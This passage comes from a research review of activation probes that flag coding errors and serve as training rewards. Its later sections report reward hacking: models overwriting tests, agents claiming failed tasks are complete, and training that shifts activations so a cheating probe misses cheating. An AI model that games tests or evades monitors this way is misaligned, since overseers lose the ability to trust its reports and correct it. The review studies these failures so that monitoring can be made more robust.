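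After a probe flags a likely error, it can also help choose what to do next. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which apparently concerns multi-step questions and not code, describes three options. The system can tell the model to check its work, regenerate the previous step, or sample four versions of the current step and keep the one with the lowest error score from the probe. The last option would be easy to apply to lines of code, but it needs a probe that can distinguish good from bad versions of the same line.

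Probe-triggered repair raised accuracy for all eight models tested in *Legible Failures* (2026). Each model read six pairings followed by 256 tokens of code-like filler, and then had to recall one of the pairings. A probe predicted the right answer from the model's activations. If this prediction differed from the model's output, the system pushed the activation from the typical value for the model's answer toward the typical value for the probe's. The push also made some correct answers wrong when the probe's prediction was incorrect. Because the probe picked one of six possible answers, it could both flag an error and identify a correction. A correctness probe for code can flag an error but can't identify the correction, such as whether a loop should start at 0 or 2.

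### Restarting a coding agent

Early alarms would save the most with coding agents, whose runs are long and expensive. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and agent software. Its monitors had access only to the text of each run, and used counts of the agent's actions, embeddings of its first steps, and a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters. After 20,000 tokens, their within-problem AUC was about 0.50, so they predicted which attempts at a task would succeed no better than chance. By that point, 88 percent of the runs in the largest dataset had already run tests and 33 percent had edited code.

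Srinivasan and colleagues then used the recorded runs to simulate restarts under a fixed token budget. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, restarting on the monitor's alarm solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same number of runs at random. Almost all of this gain came from not restarting easy tasks, while identifying bad attempts contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points. Letting the agent continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens than either kind of restart in 216 of 224 settings. An agent that restarts after 20,000 tokens has only 55,000 left and loses what it has learned about the project. Attempts at the same task also usually have the same outcome.

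A restart is more attractive when it keeps the work already done. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) describes a text-based monitor that triggers retries while keeping the agent's code edits. The paper reports that these retries raised the share of tasks solved by Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, while restarts from scratch raised it only to 66.8 percent.

Activations might reveal failures that the text doesn't show yet. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs and placed the decisive error at a median of seven steps, well before any visible sign of failure. But the annotators knew that these runs had failed, which makes an early mistake easier to find. Silva and colleagues' agent probes read activations but don't compare attempts at the same task, so we don't know whether they would beat the text-based monitors.

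### Repairing a program after an error message

Even perfect error detection helps only if the model can fix the error. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair each failing program. After each failure, the model received the task, its previous code and the error message. Pass rates rose by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 on MBPP, mostly in the first two rounds.

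The tests that produced the error messages also decided whether a program counted as solved, so these gains again compare up to five tries with one. But Arimbur also sampled five independent programs per task from four of the models, which is a better comparison. The results on HumanEval were:

| Model | First attempt | After up to four repairs | Five independent programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
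| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from having more tries. Seeing the error helped two models solve four to six more tasks out of 164, made no difference for Qwen3, and reduced the number solved by the smallest model. The comparison isn't exact, because the repairs used a temperature of 0 and the independent programs used 0.8.

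Arimbur also reports that repair needs fewer tokens than the other method. With Llama 3.3 70B, for example, repair used 112,000 tokens and the other method used 231,000. But the repair loop stopped once a program passed, while the other method apparently always generated five programs. If the other method had also stopped at the first success, and had failed about as often as the repair loop, it would have needed fewer than 70,000 tokens.

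How well repair works depends on the type of error. On HumanEval, the models fixed about 77 percent of errors caused by undefined names, 66 percent of syntax errors and 45 percent of failed assertions, where the program runs but returns a wrong answer. The odd-position loop belongs to the last group. Failed assertions are harder to trace than undefined names because the error message gives little information about the cause. Correctness probes are meant mainly to catch these wrong-answer errors, since a compiler or a trial run already finds most of the others.

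The larger gains on MBPP may partly reflect its vague task descriptions. If the error message includes the failed test, it gives the model an input and the expected output, which clarifies the task as well as revealing the bug. When Arimbur tried four of the models on 50 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, they solved only 10 to 16 percent even after all the repairs.

### Noticing an error without tests

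An internal signal would be most useful when no test reports the error, which is also when models are much worse at correcting themselves. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), a study of repair loops, cites surveys which found that self-correction depends strongly on where the feedback comes from and that unclear protocols can exaggerate the gains. Arimbur cites an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved little or got worse when it debugged its programs with tests it wrote.

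Coding agents also declare tasks complete when their work fails the tests. *SWE-Residual* (2026) collected 198 such cases. In those from DeepSWE, a benchmark of software projects, the median submission passed 98.4 percent of the tests, and about half of the submissions failed only one to three. This suggests that many of the errors left for an internal signal to find are small ones in otherwise working code. The collection includes only failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake.

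The clearest example of a model interrupting itself comes from an experiment on explanations rather than code. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, the researchers asked models to explain 38 everyday and technical topics while steering them toward an unrelated subject. In the main experiment, Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4 percent of its answers, with phrases such as "Wait, I made a mistake!". In about half of these cases, or 3.8 percent of all answers, the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models did this in fewer than 1 percent of answers. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers.

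Some of this behavior depends on 26 sparse autoencoder features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching them off lowered the share of improved restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while switching off random features did not reduce restarts. But an answer about body positions is an obvious error when the question is about probability. A loop that wrongly starts at 1 looks like ordinary code, so these results provide little evidence about whether a model would notice it.

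Restarting more often didn't make the restarts more successful. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7 percent of answers, but about the same share of restarts led to an improvement as without that instruction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also increased the number of restarts without raising their success rate.

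## Can a probe on activations serve as a training reward?

Selecting, steering and retrying all leave the model's parameters unchanged, so the model is just as likely to write a faulty program next time. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, so using an accurate enough probe's score as the reward could make the model better at writing code. But no published study appears to have trained a code model this way with a correctness probe. The closest evidence comes from training on factual claims, tool use and math, and from code experiments in which tests still supply the reward and activations play a smaller part.

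### From scores to updates

A common training method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same task.
2. Each answer gets a reward, such as 1 for a program that passes all the tests and 0 for any other.
3. Training adjusts the parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely.

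The strength of the adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight programs for the odd-elements task and one of them works. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the working program has an advantage of 2.65 and each failing one has −0.38. GRPO applies a program's advantage to every token in it, so in a failing program it discourages the harmless first line of the odd-position loop as strongly as the mistaken 1.

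If all eight programs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With Codex's 0.17 chance of success, this would happen in 23 percent of groups, and in most groups on harder tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding the share of tests a program passes in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. This produced more frequent learning signals but didn't reliably improve the final models, because the updates did not consistently favor fully correct programs.

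### Where tests fall short

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running the code whenever tests are available. A probe could still add something in three situations:

- **Missing tests.** Complete test suites are rare for the larger tasks given to coding agents.
- **Partial programs.** Most tests need a finished program, while a probe can score each line or step.
- **Qualities that tests don't measure.** An agent can pass the tests by editing them, for instance.

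A probe is one of several possible substitutes for missing tests. Zhu and colleagues used CodeScaler, their text-based reward model, to train models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. On two synthetic datasets, this outperformed training with tests by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model improved it about as much as training with correct labels. A reward can also come from comparing the outputs of several programs on the same inputs, as in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*.

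The closest test of an internal reward on code used output confidence instead of activations. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems with four different confidence rewards. The best reached 16.6 percent on LiveCodeBench after 30 training steps, compared with 15.4 percent for test-based training after 100 steps. But scores with all four rewards then leveled off or declined, and one had fallen to 9.3 percent by step 200.

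The models trained with confidence rewards learned to write shorter answers, which received higher confidence scores regardless of the problem's difficulty. By step 100, their answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained with tests still wrote about 5,300. Starting with confidence rewards and then switching to tests brought no significant benefit either.

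A probe that partly measures length would encourage a similar shortcut. In early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models easily evaded simple probes as their responses grew longer during training.

### Reward, step score or baseline

A probe can enter training in three places, and a wrong score does different damage in each:

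| Role | What the score determines | Effect of a wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Which programs become more likely | Training can favor broken programs |
| Step score | Which parts of an attempt get credit | Training can favor bad steps, although the final test result may counteract this |
| Baseline | The expected reward, which training subtracts from the actual one | Updates become noisier but stay right on average |

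### The probe as the reward

The most complete experiment with a probe as the reward is about facts, not code. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. Their system works as follows:

1. A probe locates the parts of an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. Another probe estimates whether the claim is false. Its AUC was 0.94 on validation data.
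3. If the claim looks false, the model chooses in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
4. One probe scores retractions and another scores corrections. The system multiplies this score by two ratings from the original model, for whether the response is readable and whether it is on topic.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

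The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. The probes learned to imitate its judgments at a much lower cost.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, rather than the activations of the model being trained. A model can raise a probe's score without giving better answers by changing its activations while writing the same text, or by writing text that misleads the probe. Using a frozen copy rules out the first, so the odd-position loop would get the same score at the end of training as at the beginning.

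A model trained this way could still produce misleading text. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model in their experiment learned the intended behavior more easily than it learned to evade the probe, but they warn that this could change with more training.

The full system reduced false claims by 58 percent. This figure has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 |
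| Responses inserted into the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections deal with the false claims themselves | 13 |

Only 10 points of the 58 percent reduction come from the trained model writing without help. The other 48 require the probes to keep running after training, and reaching 58 percent also requires choosing the best of 32 responses to each suspected false claim. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted responses already achieved a reduction of roughly 31 percent, so training accounts for about half of the total at most.

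The system also left many errors in place. It caught 56 percent of the trained model's false claims. Of those, it corrected 22 percent, properly retracted 36 percent and mishandled 42 percent. Gemini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently, although the team checked many judgments by hand.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The savings would be far smaller for code with a good test suite, because running tests is already cheap. Most of the successful responses in their study were also retractions, which have no equivalent in code, because admitting that a loop is wrong may help the user but doesn't fix the program.

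### What a noisy reward would do to code

GRPO compares answers to the same task, so a reward probe needs a high within-problem AUC. A probe that measures only difficulty gives all eight programs the same score, so every advantage is zero. The probes in *Features as Rewards* made a similar comparison, choosing among 256 responses to the same false claim, and beat Gemma's own ratings by almost 15 percentage points.

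The evidence for code is weaker. Campos and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-Coder had a within-problem AUC of 0.62. If the model writes two programs for a task and only one works, the probe scores the working one higher 62 percent of the time and the failing one higher 38 percent of the time. The opposing updates partly cancel, leaving 24 percent of the effect that rewarding test results would have. For GPT-OSS-20B, with a within-problem AUC of 0.78, 56 percent of the effect remains.

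Pairs where both programs pass or both fail are a bigger problem. Tests give the two programs equal rewards, so the model doesn't change. A probe will almost always score one slightly higher, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized update. That update favors whatever else the probe responds to, such as length or style. If each program has a 17 percent chance of passing, 72 percent of pairs have the same result. Skipping the division would reduce the problem but not remove it.

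### Near misses on code

Two studies used activations to discourage cheating in code training. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems in an environment where it could edit the tests. They subtracted a probe's score for test tampering and similar shortcuts from the reward. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent. Honest solutions that also passed hidden tests rose from 3–6 percent of attempts to 16–17 percent.

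The visible tests don't measure this quality. But the probe detects cheating, so it doesn't penalize an honest attempt that starts the loop at 1. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) likewise describes using activations to weaken the reward for tampering with the grader on LeetCode problems.

*Silence the Judge* (2026) comes closer to a correctness reward, though it concerns reasoning in general. It bases the reward on how the final activations of several answers cluster, because correct answers tended to lie close together while wrong ones were scattered. On code, this would probably fail when most attempts make the same mistake, as would choosing programs by whether their outputs agree.

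### Scoring intermediate steps

A coding agent can take dozens of steps before the final tests run, and GRPO then gives every step the same credit. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) tried to score each step with a probe. Its model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to complete tasks by calling outside tools, not by writing programs.

The first experiment tested whether probes still work after an earlier mistake. Both examples in each test pair ended in the same step, but the steps before it were correct in one and contained an error in the other. Probes on activations did much worse after an error, while probes on attention patterns, which show which earlier tokens the model draws on, lost less accuracy.

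In a harder test, every history contained a mistake, and the next step was wrong if it followed from the mistake and right if it contradicted it. The activation probes scored at or below chance, so they tended to rank the wrong steps above the right ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that these probes measure whether a step fits what came before, which matches correctness only when the history is right. However, they trained the probes only on correct histories, so adding flawed ones to the training data might reduce the problem.

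The same could happen with code. Suppose an agent has misread the odd-elements task and written the comment "check positions 1, 3, 5". Starting the loop at 0 would fix the mistake but contradict the comment, so a reward for consistency would discourage the fix.

PAIR corrects the activation probe in two stages. The first is a logistic regression on the activation, trained on correct histories. The second is also a logistic regression. It combines the first one's score with attention statistics and learns from both correct and flawed histories when to adjust that score.

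The table shows the share of tasks solved after training with different rewards, averaged over three runs:

| Reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Activation probe on the last token | 13.7% | 38.4% |
| Best other internal signal | 22.2% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini judging each step | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| PAIR score used directly | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| PAIR score compared with the attempt's running average | 24.9% | 45.0% |

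The ordinary activation probe had an AUC of 0.90 for steps on GTA, yet using it as a reward was no better than using the final result alone. The full version of PAIR did best on both benchmarks, but much of its lead comes from comparing each score with the running average, which the other probes' rewards did not do. Without that comparison, PAIR leads the best of them by only about one percentage point. This lead may be noise, since the standard deviations between runs were 2.5 to 6 points for the methods in the table.

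Another way to score a step is to estimate how much it changes the chance of success. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) estimated this chance before and after each paragraph of a math solution by having models finish the solution several times from each point. It then trained a probe to predict the difference between the two estimates. The task's difficulty affects both, so much of its effect should cancel out.

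Less than 1 percent of the activation's entries were enough for the prediction. Xu and colleagues call these entries dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. They used the probe to guide a search, not to train a model. At each paragraph, the probe chose among four candidates, which raised average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for random choices. Their only test on code was on MBPP+, with a related probe that predicts success from the prompt.

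Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, did train models on code, but kept correctness labels as the reward. Their method, SHEAR, uses activations only to decide which tokens get the most credit or blame:

1. It splits each answer into overlapping stretches of tokens.
2. For every stretch in a failing answer, it finds the most similar stretch in any correct answer to the same task, and vice versa. Similarity depends on how far apart the two sets of activations are.
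3. It multiplies each token's advantage by this distance, so tokens unlike anything in the opposing group change the most.

Ideally, a failing program's opening lines would resemble those of a working one and receive little penalty, while the part around the mistaken 1 would receive more. The weights are never negative, so a poor signal can penalize the wrong lines but can't cause a failing program to be rewarded. Chen, He and colleagues report improvements over standard GRPO on five code benchmarks. SHEAR shows how activations can add detail to a test result, but it still needs tests.

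### Predicting the expected reward

The safest role for a probe is to estimate the baseline, which is the group mean in GRPO. Even a bad baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Suppose a model starts its loop at 0 or 1 with a probability of 0.5 each, and only 0 works. Treating the choice as a single adjustable number, the push toward 0 is 0.5 × (reward − baseline) after a 0 and −0.5 × (reward − baseline) after a 1:

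| Baseline | Push after a 0 | Push after a 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The average update is 0.25 with any baseline, but only the accurate baseline of 0.5 gives the same update every time. Other baselines add noise, so training needs more samples to find the right direction.

Using a probe to set the baseline works only if the baseline doesn't depend on the program being scored. A perfect correctness probe applied to the finished program would set the baseline to 1 for a working program and 0 for a failing one. The reward minus the baseline would then always be zero, and the model would learn nothing.

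*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called POISE. The model writes two answers to each task, and a linear probe predicts the baseline for each answer from the activations of the other. The probe also uses the entropy of the model's token probabilities, and it keeps learning as the model changes. When the probe instead predicted each answer's baseline from that answer's own activations, Qwen3-4B's average score on math benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7 percent.

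A baseline probe only has to predict how often the model solves a task. Probes on code do this well, and their difficulty with comparing attempts at the same task doesn't matter here. The model also gets no extra reward for raising the probe's prediction, so training doesn't push the model to distort it.

Choi and colleagues trained two models on a mix of six subjects, including code. They compared POISE with RLOO, which also writes two answers per task but uses the other answer's actual reward as the baseline, and with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that writes eight. All methods had the same computing budget. The pass rates on code were:

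| Model | Benchmark | Before training | RLOO | DAPO | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | HumanEval | 87.2% | 93.9% | 95.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | MBPP | 80.2% | 83.4% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench | 22.6% | 30.8% | 24.7% | 35.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | HumanEval | 15.2% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | MBPP | 53.0% | 67.2% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LiveCodeBench | 6.8% | 32.6% | 25.8% | 30.8% |

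RLOO is the best comparison, because it differs from POISE mainly in the baseline. POISE beat RLOO by an average of 2.4 percentage points across the three benchmarks with Qwen3-4B and 1.4 with OLMo-3-7B. However, RLOO did better with OLMo on LiveCodeBench, and some of the other gaps amount to only a few tasks. The results suggest that a probe can make code training somewhat more efficient, but the method still relied on external verifiers to check whether programs were correct.

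### Training the activations themselves

Training can also act on the activations without using a probe. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, added a second goal to DAPO that makes the activations of correct answers to the same problem more alike. The method, Hidden-Align, applies this goal only at the token just before the final answer:

total loss = DAPO loss + 0.001 × (1 − average similarity of correct answers)

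Average accuracy on eight math benchmarks rose by 3.8 percentage points for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 6.2 for the 4-billion model and 5.4 for the 14-billion model. Wang and colleagues didn't test the method on code. A program has no single token just before the answer, and two correct programs can use different algorithms, so it isn't obvious which activations should match.

They also tried pushing the activations of correct and incorrect answers apart, which might make correctness easier for a probe to detect. Qwen3-4B averaged 41.2 percent accuracy on four of the benchmarks with this goal and 41.7 percent without it.

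## Does the probe still work once a model is trained against it?

A probe's AUC before training measures how well it scores programs written by the original model. Reinforcement learning then changes both the model's programs and its activations in ways that raise the reward. If the probe supplies that reward, training can produce the programs that the probe gets wrong.

### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

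Suppose a model writes 100 programs for the odd-elements task and a probe scores them as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Kind of program | Number | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 17 | 0.9 |
| Failing | 81 | 0.1 |
| Failing, with a feature the probe mistakes for correctness | 2 | 1.0 |

The AUC starts at 0.98, because each working program ranks above 81 of the 83 failing ones. At first, the working and the misjudged programs both score above average, so GRPO makes both more common. As the other failing programs disappear, the average score rises above 0.9. Working programs then score below average, so GRPO makes them less common. When 90 of 100 programs are misjudged, 9 work, and 1 fails in the ordinary way, the AUC has fallen to 0.01 and pass@1 from 17 to 9 percent, even though the probe hasn't changed.

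The same flaw does much less damage in best-of-N selection. Ten programs from the original model would include a misjudged one only 18 percent of the time, and selection doesn't make such programs more common. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for text-based reward models, finds that accuracy is a good guide for best-of-N but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a fixed set of answers can mislead, because during training the reward model scores only new answers from the model being trained. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with training results, while accuracy on the training prompts was a better guide.

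Errors are far less harmful if they are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and describe the effect of random errors with a simple formula:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

Learning slows in proportion as J falls, stops at J = 0 and goes backwards when J is negative. In one experiment they review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on a math benchmark even though the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. But in an arithmetic experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted every answer containing a certain word led to a pass@1 of 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a correct checker. Unlike a random error, this one was predictable, so the model could learn to trigger it by writing the word.

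Unit tests also make errors that follow a pattern. A test suite of lists like [7, 7] accepts the odd-position loop every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies these persistent errors in a real test suite and contrasts them with the random noise that most robustness studies add. A correctness probe probably has the same weakness, since it may respond to length or style, which a model can change.

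### Three ways for a probe to fail

Suppose a probe gives the odd-position loop a score of 0.2 before training, and after training the model's failing programs score 0.8. There are three possible reasons:

- **Exploited mistakes.** The model now writes a different program that also starts at position 1 but that the probe would have scored 0.8 from the beginning.
- **Shifted activations.** The model writes the same loop, but the reward has changed its activations so that the probe now gives the loop 0.8.
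- **Staleness.** The activations have changed for reasons unrelated to the probe, such as learning to pass tests, and the old direction no longer fits them.

To tell a change in the text from a change in the activations, one can give the same program to both models and subtract:

representation drift = score with the trained model − score with the original model

A shift or staleness causes drift, but an exploited mistake does not, because the probe gives the same wrong score on both models' activations. Telling a shift from staleness requires a similar training run in which the probe doesn't affect the reward.

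Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the effect of a probe on training into two parts, making text with a good score more likely and changing the score of the same text. The second part is present only when gradients flow through the probe, meaning that training calculates how each parameter affects the probe's score and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number and has only the first part, so one might expect it to leave the activations readable. Fel and colleagues also prefer the word "circumvention" to "obfuscation" when a probe fails after training, because training can cause the failure without any intention on the model's part.

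### A penalty for cheating on code

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this on code in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 400 steps on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, but the model could get all 3.5 points by overwriting the tests. Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds, which mainly determine the order of the problems. Without monitoring, the model ended up cheating in all ten runs.

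The team then added a probe trained on examples of deception from outside the coding task. They set its threshold so that it flagged 5 percent of the honest examples in its validation data, and subtracted 3 points from every flagged program. Most runs still ended in cheating, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model.

For comparison, they simulated monitors by taking the true labels and reversing some at random. Simulated monitors that were right only 70 or 90 percent of the time did as well as the real probe or better, both at preventing cheating and at preserving the ability to solve problems. The next table extends a calculation that Wong and colleagues made for the 90 percent monitor. It assumes that an honest attempt always compiles and works 35 percent of the time:

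| Monitor | Cheating flagged | Honest programs flagged | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The ordinary probe missed about half of the cheating in programs collected before it was used in training, so cheating had an advantage from the start. This explains part of the probe's failure without assuming that the model's activations changed. But cheating has almost the same advantage under the 70 percent monitor, about 0.7 points, and that monitor did at least as well. This supports the idea that the pattern of a monitor's errors matters as well as their number.

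The activations did change too. In the runs with the ordinary probe, the model first wrote cheating programs that the probe would also have missed on the original model's activations. Representation drift followed once cheating had become common. Negative drift means that the same text looks more honest to the probe, whose scores range from 0 to 1:

| Probe | Runs | Average drift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | All seeds | −0.24 |
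| In-domain probe | The three seeds that supplied its training data | 0.0 |
| In-domain probe | Seven new seeds | −0.32 |

No gradients flowed through the probe, so an ordinary penalty was enough to cause the drift. Two further results suggest that the penalty, rather than staleness, was responsible. The drift was concentrated at layer 22, where the probe read the activations, with some at layer 18, none at layer 9 and slightly positive values at layers 27 and 35. There was also no drift when the team dropped flagged programs from training instead of penalizing them.

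The in-domain probe was trained on cheating and honest programs from three unmonitored runs and had an AUC of 0.98. It suppressed cheating on both the seeds from those runs and new seeds. However, the activations did not shift only on the three old seeds, where the runs repeated the training that had supplied the probe's examples. To get the same stability, a developer would have to let a model learn to cheat, train a probe on the result, and then restart training with the same data in the same order, which is too expensive for most large training runs.

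In one run with a more sensitive threshold, the model never started cheating, but the probe flagged about 60 percent of its programs early on. By the end the probe flagged almost none, and its average score for the same text had fallen by 0.2. When the team tested it on known cheating programs from other runs, it caught 48 percent, down from 89 percent before training. Inspecting the model's programs would not have revealed this decline.

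### From cheating to correctness

Like the probe in *HACKTRACE*, this one detects cheating rather than broken code, and honest programs still earn points based on the tests. The size of the drift is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a correctness reward.

The mechanism is more likely to carry over. The experiment shows that a probe's score can change a code model's activations even when it enters training only as a number, and that a high AUC beforehand doesn't prevent this. Training could put more pressure on a correctness probe that replaced tests, because the probe would supply the entire reward and no test would reward working programs. The probe would also start with more mistakes for the model to exploit, because the within-problem AUCs that Campos and colleagues measured for correctness were far below the in-domain cheating probe's 0.98.

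### Staleness without pressure

Training with ordinary test results can also make a probe less accurate. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed public checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B from a GRPO run with a coding reward. The probe had no influence on the training, and it predicted the right answer in a recall task rather than whether code was correct. In this task, which is like the one in *Legible Failures*, a model reads several pairings and later has to name the partner of one item.

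A probe fitted to the model at the start of training fell from 86.4 to 71.4 percent accuracy. When the researchers fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79.2 percent, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss could mean that the model kept less of the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured staleness more broadly in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with probes for harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and prompts a model should refuse. Fine-tuning the models with small added sets of parameters lowered the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of the cases tested, depending on the method. Storing the models' parameters at lower precision did so in only 1 to 3 percent. Probes for personal information were the most fragile,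 with a drop of that size in 57 percent of cases across all the updates, compared with 8 percent for the refusal probes. These figures don't show how long a correctness probe would last, because that depends so much on what the probe detects.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary test of four models trained only by reinforcement learning, in which the original probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. But these models' activations were nearly identical to those of their base models, and the paper warns against drawing conclusions about reinforcement learning in general.

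How well a probe works after training may also depend on which token it reads. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for authorship still worked on the tokens of a text after further training, but did less well at the position where the model forms its answer. If the same holds for code, a probe on the program's tokens should keep working longer than one on the model's activation after a question about correctness.

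### Scoring with the original model

The most direct protection is to apply the probe to a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues did when training against false claims. This rules out both shifted activations and staleness. After training, they also tried their reward probes on the trained model's activations. Choosing the best of 32 responses worked about equally well with either model's activations, so training had apparently not made the probes less effective, though this comparison used a single training run.

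Fel and colleagues report a similar advantage when training models to be less harmful. A probe on a frozen copy led to less harmful answers than continually updated probes did, at the same level of general ability, and harmfulness remained easier to detect in the trained model. They also found that the original probe stays largely reliable if no gradients flow through it. However, Wong and colleagues saw drift even though no gradients flowed through their probe, so blocking gradients is probably not enough in every setting.

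A frozen copy can't stop the model from exploiting mistakes the probe already makes. In the invented example with 100 programs, programs of the misjudged kind would score 1.0 on the copy's activations throughout training. The probe also has to score programs that the copy would rarely have written. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. The copy adds relatively little computation, since it only has to process each program once.

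### Refitting the probe

Refitting the probe addresses changes in the activations, and the evidence for it is fairly good. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes updated after every training step, with gradients flowing through both. Models trained against fixed probes soon fully satisfied the training objective but still complied with harmful requests. Training against updated probes made the models less harmful and, in a separate experiment, raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New probes fitted after training detected harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as probes did in the original models.

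This is consistent with the results from a frozen copy. A fixed probe can become inaccurate as training changes the model's activations, but a frozen copy's activations for a given input stay the same.

With the updated probes, however, some of the less harmful answers were disrupted text, especially from Mistral 7B. The probe penalized harmful content but didn't specify what a good answer looks like. A correctness probe could have the same problem if the model found odd or empty programs that score well.

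The researchers refitted their probes on the same labeled texts each time, using new activations. That corrects for drift in the activations but doesn't add examples of new kinds of mistakes. For code, one could also test a sample of the model's latest programs and add them to the probe's training data, labeled by the test results. Programs the probe had misjudged would then be included with the right label before they became dominant. This requires tests for at least some of the tasks, and no study here has tried it with a correctness probe.

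Duan repaired stale probes without labels by running the same texts through the original and fine-tuned models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 stale probes in a targeted test. But these probes had become stale through ordinary fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for a model trained against the probe.

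### Pooling over tokens and lighter penalties

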